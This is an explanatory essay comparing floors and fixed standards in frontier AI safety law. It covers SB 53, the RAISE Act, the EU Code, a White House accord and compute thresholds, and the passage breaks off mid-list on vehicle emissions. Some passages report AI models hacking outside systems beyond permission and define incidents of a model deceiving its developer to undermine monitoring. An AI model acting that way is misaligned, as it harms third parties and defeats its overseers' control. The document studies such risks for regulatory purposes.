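# Minimum floors and fixed standards in regulating the safety of frontier AI models

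## What floors and fixed standards are

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and only a handful of companies build them. These models might help somebody make a biological weapon, and worries of this kind have led several governments to regulate these companies. A government can set a floor, which is a minimum that developers may exceed, or a fixed standard, which is a requirement that every developer must meet in the same way. The choice affects how easily officials can check compliance and how much room developers have to improve on what the rule's writers had in mind.

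A duty to test, before release, whether a model helps people make biological weapons could be written either way. A floor might say, "The developer must test the model at least as thoroughly as the regulator's reference test does." A fixed standard might say, "The developer must run the regulator's reference test exactly as published and report the score." Suppose the reference test consists of 500 written questions, and a developer comes to think that they measure the wrong thing, because what matters is whether a novice gets further in a laboratory with the model than without it.

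Under the floor, the developer can either ask the model the 500 questions or run a laboratory trial, provided it can show that the trial is at least as thorough. If it chooses the trial, somebody has to decide whether a laboratory trial is at least as thorough as a questionnaire, which may be hard. Under the fixed standard, the developer has to ask the 500 questions. It may also run the trial for its own purposes, but the trial won't count towards compliance. Giving the model better tools or more attempts at each question might reveal more, but it would break the protocol. The fixed standard gives officials scores that they can compare across companies, and they can check compliance by checking that the developer followed the protocol.

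### Two questions inside the choice

The two wordings differ in whether the developer may go beyond the rule and in what the rule specifies. A performance standard specifies the result and lets the developer choose the means. It might require, for example, that outside testers obtain usable weapon instructions in no more than one of every thousand attempts. A prescriptive standard specifies the means, such as a named test or a named filter. A management-based rule requires the developer to write and follow its own plan for controlling the risk. Any of these three types of rule can either allow or forbid going further.

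| What the rule states | Floor (firms may do more) | Uniform (everyone does the same) |
|---|---|---|
| A result (performance standard) | A factory keeps its sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level. It may emit less. | A shop's scale shows one kilogram for a one-kilogram weight. Any mechanism will do, but a reading that is too high breaks the rule just as one that is too low does. |
| A means (prescriptive standard) | A landlord fits at least one smoke alarm on each storey. The landlord may fit more. | A hazard sign has one prescribed colour scheme. A brighter sign of the owner's own design breaks the rule. |
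| A plan (management-based rule) | A meat processor writes and follows a plan for the hazards in its plant. It may plan for more than the rule lists. | Every school fills in the same evacuation form under the same headings, and follows what it wrote. |

The smoke-alarm rule is a floor, but it leaves the landlord very little freedom to try something else. So the argument that floors are good because they encourage invention holds only for some floors, depending on what they specify. The scale rule is a performance standard and is completely uniform.

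The school form is the odd one among these examples, because the more of the plan it dictates, the less planning the school does. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, the article that gave these rules their name, warn that very detailed planning requirements can destroy the flexibility that makes such rules attractive. Two of their American examples differ greatly in how much detail they require. Massachusetts asked firms that use toxic chemicals to make "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less. The federal rule on chemical accidents listed eight matters that a firm's operating procedures had to cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections.

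People in the field use these labels loosely. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese, 2019) presents the findings of a National Academies committee on industries such as pipelines and offshore drilling. The committee heard "performance-based" used both for rules that state a result and for rules that demand a plan. Its own grid of rule types also includes the general duty, such as a duty to keep a workplace free from recognised hazards. A general duty leaves nearly everything to the firm, and penalties tend to come after the harm. The committee also pointed out that if there is only one way to reach a result, a rule that states the result is no more flexible than a rule that names the method. This could easily happen with AI. If only one technique can stop a model from giving dangerous answers, a required refusal rate amounts to an order to use that technique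 until someone finds another.

### A floor for developers and a floor for states

In American debates, "floor" often has another meaning. A federal law is a floor if states may demand more than it does, and a ceiling if they may not. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, calls a ceiling a "unitary federal choice". Congress creates a ceiling by preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

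Whether states may add to a federal rule is a separate question from whether developers may exceed it. Suppose Congress enacted the minimum test described above and barred the states from adding to it. A developer could still run the laboratory trial voluntarily, but California could not require it to. The law would be a floor for developers and a ceiling for states. Congress could also do the reverse, prescribing one form for reporting accidents that no developer may alter while leaving the states free to require other reports as well. Somebody who calls for "a federal floor" may therefore mean a floor for developers or a floor for states. The first yields extra safety only if some developer wants to do more than the minimum, and the second only if some legislature is willing to compel developers to do more.

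### What the rules are about

Most duties in this field concern evaluations, transparency or safeguards. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. They include red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Transparency duties require a developer to publish or report to government what its models can do, what has gone wrong and, often, its frontier AI framework, the document in which it explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harm, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering their inputs and outputs, and securing the model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model without its protections.

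A duty of any of these kinds can concern the properties of a model, such as "No model may give usable instructions for a weapon", or the conduct of its developer, such as "The company must vet everyone who can reach the weights". *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that frontier AI law should shift its focus to the company, both in what triggers a rule and in what the rule requires.

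The trigger, or coverage threshold, is the level above which a rule applies. Several proposals and laws set it at 10^26 operations of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. That same month OpenAI released o1, whose gains came largely from a new kind of reinforcement learning and from more computation when answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Counting the operations is also difficult because it is unclear whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead suggest covering any company that spends, for instance, more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development.

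Requirements that apply only to a single model would miss some dangers. A foreign government might steal an algorithm from a careless developer and use it to build its own powerful model. Dozens of small models working in parallel might do what one large model does. A company might have both a capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge. A rule that applies to each new model also needs a definition of "new model", which is hard to write because developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their existing models. A rule requiring a company to report at regular intervals on what it finds in any of its systems doesn't need that definition.

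Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to a spending threshold. The first is that a developer might split itself into several companies to stay under it. They reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this, and that it would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous abilities will spread to developers who spend far less. They concede that they have no very good answer to this. That is a large concession, because a spending threshold misses a cheap dangerous model much as a compute threshold misses an efficient one. They do think it is worth considering a compromise in which training one large model triggers duties that cover the company's conduct as a whole.

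A fixed test is hard to apply uniformly if nobody can say where one model ends and the next begins. Duties about conduct fit better with plans and floors, but they can still be strict. Ball and Ramakrishnan place the regulation of nuclear power, with its site licences, continuous inspection and detailed safety protocols, at the strict end of their range.

### The general case for each wording

The argument for prescriptive standards is mostly that they make it clear whether someone has complied. A driver and an officer with a speed camera can both tell whether the driver is doing more than 70 miles an hour, but they may disagree about whether she is driving "at a reasonable speed". Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) use this comparison in *From Principles to Rules* to introduce the trade-off for frontier AI. Specific rules are easier to follow and cheaper to enforce, but whoever writes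 them must already know which behaviour is safe.

With AI, that knowledge is often missing. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) give the example of a ban on using race as a variable in AI systems. A system can still learn to discriminate through postcodes, which correlate with race, and the ban may keep developers from detecting this. They accept fixed tests for narrow products, and think an AI-assisted brake can be required to pass the ordinary test for brakes. But they think a general-purpose model has too many uses for a fixed test, and they doubt uniform performance tests for such models almost as much as uniform design requirements.

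Performance standards let each firm look for the cheapest or best way to reach the required result, but someone has to be able to measure that result. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Coglianese calls the supposed superiority of these standards "largely theoretical, even conjectural" and describes how they go wrong. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. The containers that passed were also hard for adults to open, so some adults left them open, and the risk of poisoning rose. The first air-bag standard relied on dummies the size of an average man, and bags that met it endangered children and small adults. Firms may also design for the test instead of its purpose, or cheat, as Volkswagen did on nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years.

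Schuett and colleagues also cite Volkswagen, but as an example of firms gaming specific rules. The emissions standard was both a performance standard and a specific rule, because it set a limit on emissions and relied on a standard test procedure to measure them. Volkswagen built its cars to recognise the test. A performance standard for AI would also be a specific rule wherever the law also fixed the test. Even so, Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, does not advise against performance standards. He asks regulators to compare them with the alternatives as each would be enforced in practice.

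According to Coglianese and Lazer, a performance standard is workable if officials can measure the harm easily, and officials can identify a good method and prescribe it if firms are alike and their technology is stable. A management-based rule becomes attractive where the harm is hard to measure and the firms differ or change quickly, because the firms know far more than the regulator about their own risks. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. Coglianese and Crum recommend management-based rules for AI for much the same reasons, provided that people in the company keep monitoring the system after the plan is written.

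Knowing more does not give a firm a reason to act on it, however, and Coglianese and Lazer set out the problem as a decision in two stages. Before planning, the firm knows what planning will cost, C, and has an expectation, E(M), of what carrying out the plan will be worth to it. Once it has planned, it learns the actual value, M. What the regulator needs to do depends on the signs:

- If E(M) − C and M are both positive, the firm plans and acts without any rule.
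- If E(M) − C is negative but M is positive, a penalty for failing to plan is enough.
- If E(M) − C is positive but M is negative, the firm plans willingly and then needs a push to carry the plan out.
- If both are negative, which they think is the most common case, the regulator has to enforce planning and implementation alike.

Enforcing only the second stage can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. E(M) is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, E(M) falls to minus $100,000 and the firm prefers not to plan. An AI developer is in a similar position if it must follow its own safety plan but may decide how hard to search for dangers. Coglianese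 and Lazer propose regulating the planning too, at least enough to make it visible to officials.

Planning alone sometimes leads firms to act. In a survey of plants under the Massachusetts law, which did not require firms to carry out their plans, about 80% said they had put at least some of their projects into practice. This is encouraging, but the firms were reporting on themselves, "at least some" is a low bar, and using fewer chemicals often saves money, which many AI safeguards will not do.

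Schuett and colleagues add time to the comparison. They place requirements on a scale from abstract principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") to specific rules, and they apply the scale to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. Different duties come out at different points:

- **Reporting** can be quite specific already. Officials know roughly what information they want, many companies publish model cards (short descriptions of a model), and companies have commercial reasons to hold things back.
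- **Evaluation** duties should stay abstract for now. Getting a model to show everything it can do takes prompts, tools and extra training that vary from one model to another, and its developer knows them best.
- **Safeguards against misuse** should also stay abstract, because the best techniques keep changing. A standards body could set an objective instead, such as a level of resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards.
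- **Security** of the weights lies in between, since national security agencies already know a good deal about protecting secrets.

Schuett and colleagues advise beginning mostly with principles, supervising developers closely, building up expertise in government, and writing more specific rules as good practice emerges. They present the placements as judgements, with substantial uncertainty about many of them. Regulation can also move away from specific rules. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and loosened them from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues note that those regulators started out knowing more than the industry, which is not the case with AI.

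The advice also rests on assumptions that they list, and they say a regulator who rejects these assumptions might do better with more rules. One is that developers' incentives differ from the public's. They admit that this could favour either approach, because companies with poor incentives may interpret a principle to suit themselves or follow a rule only superficially. Another is that officials can judge a company's safety practices better than they can write detailed rules. Food safety gives some reason to doubt this. American meat plants had to write their own hazard plans, and the government had inspectors in every plant. But a 2002 report by Congress's audit office, which Coglianese and Lazer cite, found that the inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans.

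## Reading current frontier AI rules: what is a floor and what is fixed

The main rules for frontier AI mix floors with fixed requirements, sometimes in a single sentence. For example, a law may fix the number of days a developer has to report an accident but let the developer decide which abilities make a model dangerous. A reader therefore has to classify each clause separately rather than the law as a whole.

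As of December 2026, five sets of rules matter most:

- SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws.
- New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the legislature then amended it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
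- Illinois's SB 315, which became law in 2026.
- The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document on how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.
- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

### How to classify a clause

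Four questions help show whether a clause sets a floor or a fixed standard. Does it specify a result, a means, a plan or just a number? Who chose its content? Would a developer that did more, or did it differently, still comply? May another government demand more? Some clauses in SB 53 look alike but have different answers to these questions.

One clause requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The legislature set this deadline, and a developer cannot extend it in its own plan. The deadline is strictly a floor on speed, since a developer may report sooner. But it is the same for every developer, and an official can check compliance by comparing the dates of discovery and reporting.

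Another clause requires large developers to send the same office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must do this "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that they specify. Three months is only a default, so a developer could write to the office and propose six, and officials who objected would have to argue about what is reasonable.

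A third clause requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten topics. This is a management-based rule because the legislature chose the topics and the developer decides what to write under each one. The developer may also add topics. SB 53 lets a company report sooner, test harder or publish more than the law requires, so it has hardly any fixed standards in the strict sense, although it does fix some numbers and the ten required topics.

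### The developer writes most of the substance

The ten topics cover most of what a safety regulator would care about. They include the thresholds a developer uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

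The law does not specify a test for finding such a risk or a level of protection against it. An official analysis for the California State Assembly states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks, so a company could presumably cover the topic of outside assessors in its framework by writing that it does not use them.

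A large developer must follow its own framework or face a penalty. It can rewrite the framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. So each company sets its own floor and can publicly lower it. In terms of Coglianese and Lazer's two stages, California enforces both the writing of the plan and its implementation, but lets the developer decide how hard to look for dangers.

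There is a serious case for this arrangement. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime, with companies designing their own risk management and government verifying their claims. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws. Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Both arguments are about where to start, and they get weaker as officials learn which methods work.

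New York and Illinois adopted most of California's structure. The most detailed comparison is *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It compares nine documents as they stood in June 2026: six state bills, the EU Code, an international set of company commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. Four duties appear in all nine: to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them. The scope varies much more, and the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state.

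The state bills began with more demanding clauses that were later dropped. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed too high a risk. This clause, which legislators removed, was the closest any of these bills came to a performance standard. Legislators also added outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. CSIS attributes such removals largely to opposition from industry. Illinois, however, kept a requirement for independent audits.

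The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. It states these duties broadly, and a separate Code of Practice gives more detail on how to meet them. Developers may use methods other than the Code's, but those that do not sign it must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying.

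The Code is more prescriptive about evaluations than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find adequate experts. Companies objected that this went beyond the EU AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exceptions could be wide, because a developer will usually have some earlier model to compare with.

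The White House Accord is almost entirely about who checks whom. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
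2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord does not specify what levels the controls should achieve. Its first layer contains one commitment to a result, that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. No state law has a similar clause. But three of the six signatories (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) had already disclosed such incidents, and the Accord attaches no consequence to further incidents. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it "formalizes industry self-regulation". The Accord mentions possible future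 laws or regulations.

### Disclosures under set headings

SB 53 is more specific about the report developers must publish when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps they took under their framework.

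Most of the first group is short enough that an official could check it in a few minutes. A reader would learn about safety from the summaries, for which the law prescribes no length, method or form. A developer may put everything into the model card it was going to publish anyway. Under SB 53, developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice, which clearly makes the requirements a floor.

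A developer may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file information about their ownership and business with the state and keep it up to date, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

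### Fixed deadlines, and what starts the clock

The most specific numbers in these rules are the deadlines for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, though CSIS says Illinois allows 15 days. The EU Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

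SB 53's reporting deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, of which the law lists four kinds. Two of them, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another organisation's computers and injures nobody will usually fit none of these categories.

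Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's AI hacked outside systems within the law's first year. Pho also reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have made no difference, because the law did not require the incident to be reported. The EU Code's separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches is a closer match for what happened.

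### Penalties and other governments

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but they face no civil penalty under the law if they don't. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

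The EU can impose much larger penalties. Developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. These fines are for breaking the Act, so signing the Code creates no separate liability.

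| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Developer picks its tests and danger thresholds and describes them | As in California | As in California, plus mandatory independent audits | Developer must use outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Developer monitors its models; an outsider assesses the controls |
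| Transparency | Published framework, plus a report on each new model under set headings | As in California, plus ownership filings | As in California, plus ownership filings | Published framework, possibly in summary | No duty to publish |
| Safeguards | Developer chooses them, then must follow its framework | As in California | As in California | Developer chooses them, for a wider range of risks | Developer chooses them; models should not hack |
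| Incident reporting | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours (15 days according to CSIS); 24 hours if imminent | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | No duty to report |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |

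SB 53 also sets a ceiling for California's cities and counties by displacing any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It cannot bind other states, and New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A company that has to report the same incident in both states will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline. Congress can preempt SB 53, and a draft called the Great American AI Act would do so for three years.

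California's law also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated federal requirements can meet California's reporting rules by complying with them, but violating them also violates California's law. This keeps the state's minimum in place while sparing developers from reporting under two sets of rules.

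### Which models the rules cover

All of these duties depend on a coverage threshold. In California, a frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training one, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. The EU Code's safety chapter applies from 10^25 operations, and the EU can also designate smaller models.

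The 10^26 threshold comes from an executive order President Biden issued in 2023. It helps developers know in advance whether the law will apply, because they can estimate training compute before training a model. It is useful only as long as the most dangerous models need more training compute than that.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" and relays a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. SB 53 counts these stages too, so the models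 seem to fall below California's threshold under the state's own counting method.

Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. A commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations and that several of its Opus models used less. This guess illustrates a gap in the law. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a *frontier model* and to report critical safety incidents involving *frontier models*. If the guess is right, Anthropic could release one of those Opus models without the report required for Fable. If that model then caused a critical safety incident, the law would encourage Anthropic to report it but not require it. The gap exists because SB 53 uses one large model to classify the company but ties most of the duties to individual models.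 Ball and Ramakrishnan's compromise would close it by having one large model trigger duties for the whole company.

The laws also differ in which compute they count:

- California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Its definition does not mention failed runs or the computing that goes into generating training data.
- The EU counts cumulative training compute, and the preamble to the AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data, meaning training material that other models produce.

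Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^25 operations on the original training run, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 5 × 10^25 on having an older model write training examples. The total is 6 × 10^25 if the examples are left out, which is below California's threshold, and 1.1 × 10^26 if they are counted, which is above it. The model is the same either way, and both totals are above the EU's threshold.

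Neither method counts the computing a model uses when it runs. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limits on how much computing an AI agent could use during a test changed its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. A model can therefore become more dangerous after release, without further training, because someone lets it use more computing.

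Outsiders have trouble telling which companies are above the compute threshold. CSIS relied on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded from these estimates that California's law would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator that doesn't want to rely on such estimates would have to ask the companies.

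### What a fixed number in a statute can do

As algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach the same capability, so any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that pace, efficiency rises eightfold in four years, and a model that once took 10^26 operations to train takes 1.25 × 10^25. New models then fall below the threshold, while old, inefficient ones that are no more capable stay above it. Efficiency may well be growing faster than that, since Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress.

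Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring in many of the missing models, but the drift would then start again. How quickly officials can correct the threshold matters more. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation. Under the final law, only the Legislature can change them. The department stopped taking public comments for the review on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure.

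The EU's fixed threshold is less of a problem because the AI Office can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and the full duties then apply. This makes it harder for developers to know in advance which duties they will face. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins. A power to designate a model after it proves unexpectedly capable meets none of these criteria, but it would catch a dangerous model trained with too little compute to reach a fixed threshold.

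Another possibility is to measure something closer to capability. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which compute does not. But it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a threshold based on loss alone would have missed the gains that set OpenAI's o1 apart. Companies also rarely publish their loss figures.

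California may end up relying less on the threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations that the state released in November 2026. Under these, the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown, an idea dropped from state bills after SB 1047 was vetoed. These are proposals, and the Legislature would have to decide how many small companies to cover. It deliberately left companies behind the frontier out of SB 53, though it acknowledged in the bill's findings that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

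## Deciding whether states may require more: evidence from vehicle emissions

California's recommendations of November 2026 go well beyond SB 53, but Congress could prevent the state from adopting them. No federal statute yet stops states from regulating frontier AI, though the White House and members of both parties have proposed one. Its drafters must decide whether states may require more than the federal rule does. Congress faced the same decision over car exhaust in the 1960s and 1970s and reached an unusual compromise that lets one state set stricter standards and lets the others copy them.

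### Why a ceiling is more than an upside-down floor

A floor guards against too little regulation and a ceiling against too much. Buzbee argues that they also differ in what happens after the federal government sets the level wrong, which it often will. Agencies and legislatures are slow, work from old information, know less than the firms they regulate and sometimes come under those firms' influence. If a federal floor is too weak, a state legislature can go further. State courts can also hear claims from people who were harmed, and these lawsuits can bring out documents that regulators never requested. A federal ceiling that is too weak stays in place until the federal government changes it.

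Buzbee also has reasons to expect weak rules more often than strict ones, at least for some dangers. In his 2009 essay *State Greenhouse Gas Regulation, Federal Climate Change Legislation, and the Preemption Sword*, he predicted that Congress would greatly weaken a climate law to win enough votes. Voters had to care about a largely invisible threat whose worst effects lay decades ahead, and people and businesses tend to prefer what they already have. Catastrophic risk from AI shares some of these features, although the incidents of 2026 have made it much more visible.

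Glicksman and Levy (2007), in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption by Federal Environmental Regulation*, ask when a ceiling needs a special justification. They point out that almost any federal safety law creates a floor, because a company that breaks it cannot defend itself by citing a weaker state law. A ceiling is harder to justify, since a stricter state law does not stop federal officials from enforcing the federal one. Every statute has to balance protection against cost, but in their view a wish to limit the burden on business may not justify a ceiling. They start from a strong presumption against displacing state authority and look for a collective-action problem, in which each state follows its own interest and the states together end up worse off.

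For frontier AI, this test gives some support to both sides. An epidemic started with a model's help would spread across state borders, so a state that pays for strict oversight gets only part of the benefit. States will therefore probably require too little without a federal floor. But a state with no frontier developers might require too much, because it could impose costs that fall almost entirely on companies and workers elsewhere. That is an argument for a ceiling. California has less reason to overreach than most states, because several of the leading developers are based there and it taxes their employees' pay.

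People who favour ceilings have three main replies to Buzbee. The first is that a company that has to report the same accident to several governments on several forms pays more in legal fees without making anyone safer. The second is that a manufacturer loses economies of scale if it has to make a different product for each state. The third is that a company that can't afford separate products will build everything to suit the strictest large state, so people in the other states will live under a rule they had no chance to vote on. Buzbee fairly presents the general form of this case as a demand for certainty, so that manufacturers can plan without "an array of uncoordinated actors" changing the rules around them.

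In his 2009 essay, he proposed a partial answer. Anyone who claims that a state law conflicts unduly with federal law would first have to prove it to a Preemption Review Committee of senior federal officials and state representatives. The committee would take evidence on the actual burden and rule on the claim, and only then could the parties go to court. He also warned that a bill that does not mention state law may become a ceiling years later, because courts sometimes find that a state law is an obstacle to a federal one merely because it strikes a different balance. Drafters who want a floor therefore need to say so in the text.

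### What each mistake costs

Whether states should be allowed to require more depends on which mistakes are likely, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a federal law sets how much testing frontier developers must do, and Congress doesn't revisit it for five years. If states may add requirements, their different forms and deadlines cost the industry $20 million a year, or $100 million over the five years.

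- **The federal level is too low.** Further tests would cost $100 million a year and prevent $400 million a year in expected harm, so leaving them out loses $300 million a year. Under a ceiling, this continues for five years and comes to $1.5 billion. Under a floor, a large state requires the missing tests after one year and developers run them on all their models. The loss is $300 million, plus $100 million for paperwork.
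- **The federal level is too high.** The required tests cost $200 million a year and prevent only $50 million in harm, which loses $750 million over five years. No state can lower a federal minimum, so a floor does not help and the paperwork brings the total to $850 million.
- **The federal level is right, but a state overreaches.** Its extra tests waste $150 million a year until it repeals them after two years. With the paperwork, the floor costs $400 million. A ceiling costs nothing.

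The floor saves $1.1 billion when the federal level is too low. It costs an extra $100 million when the level is too high and an extra $400 million when a state overreaches. Even if state overreach were the only other possible outcome, the floor would have the lower expected cost whenever the chance of a weak federal law was above about 27% (400 divided by 1,500).

The floor does better in this example mainly because the state acts after one year and Congress takes five. If Congress could also repair a weak law within a year, the loss would be $300 million under the ceiling and $400 million under the floor. The example also assumes that the state picks useful tests. The size of the possible harm, however, strengthens the case for a floor, since a single catastrophe could cost far more than $400 million a year. Neither arrangement corrects a federal rule that is too strict. Only Congress or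 a federal agency can do that, which is one reason to give federal rules a review date whether or not they let states require more.

### Two standards for cars

California began regulating exhaust before the federal government did, because of the smog in Los Angeles. When Congress took over the field in 1967, carmakers wanted a single national rule and California wanted to keep its own. The Clean Air Act now works in four steps:

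1. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on what new vehicles may emit. Carmakers may emit less.
2. Section 209 forbids the states to set emission standards of their own for new vehicles.
3. The same section tells the EPA to waive this ban for any state that had its own standards before 30 March 1966, which means only California. The state has to determine that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA may refuse if that determination is arbitrary, if California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards fail the Act's own requirements, including enough time for carmakers to develop the technology.
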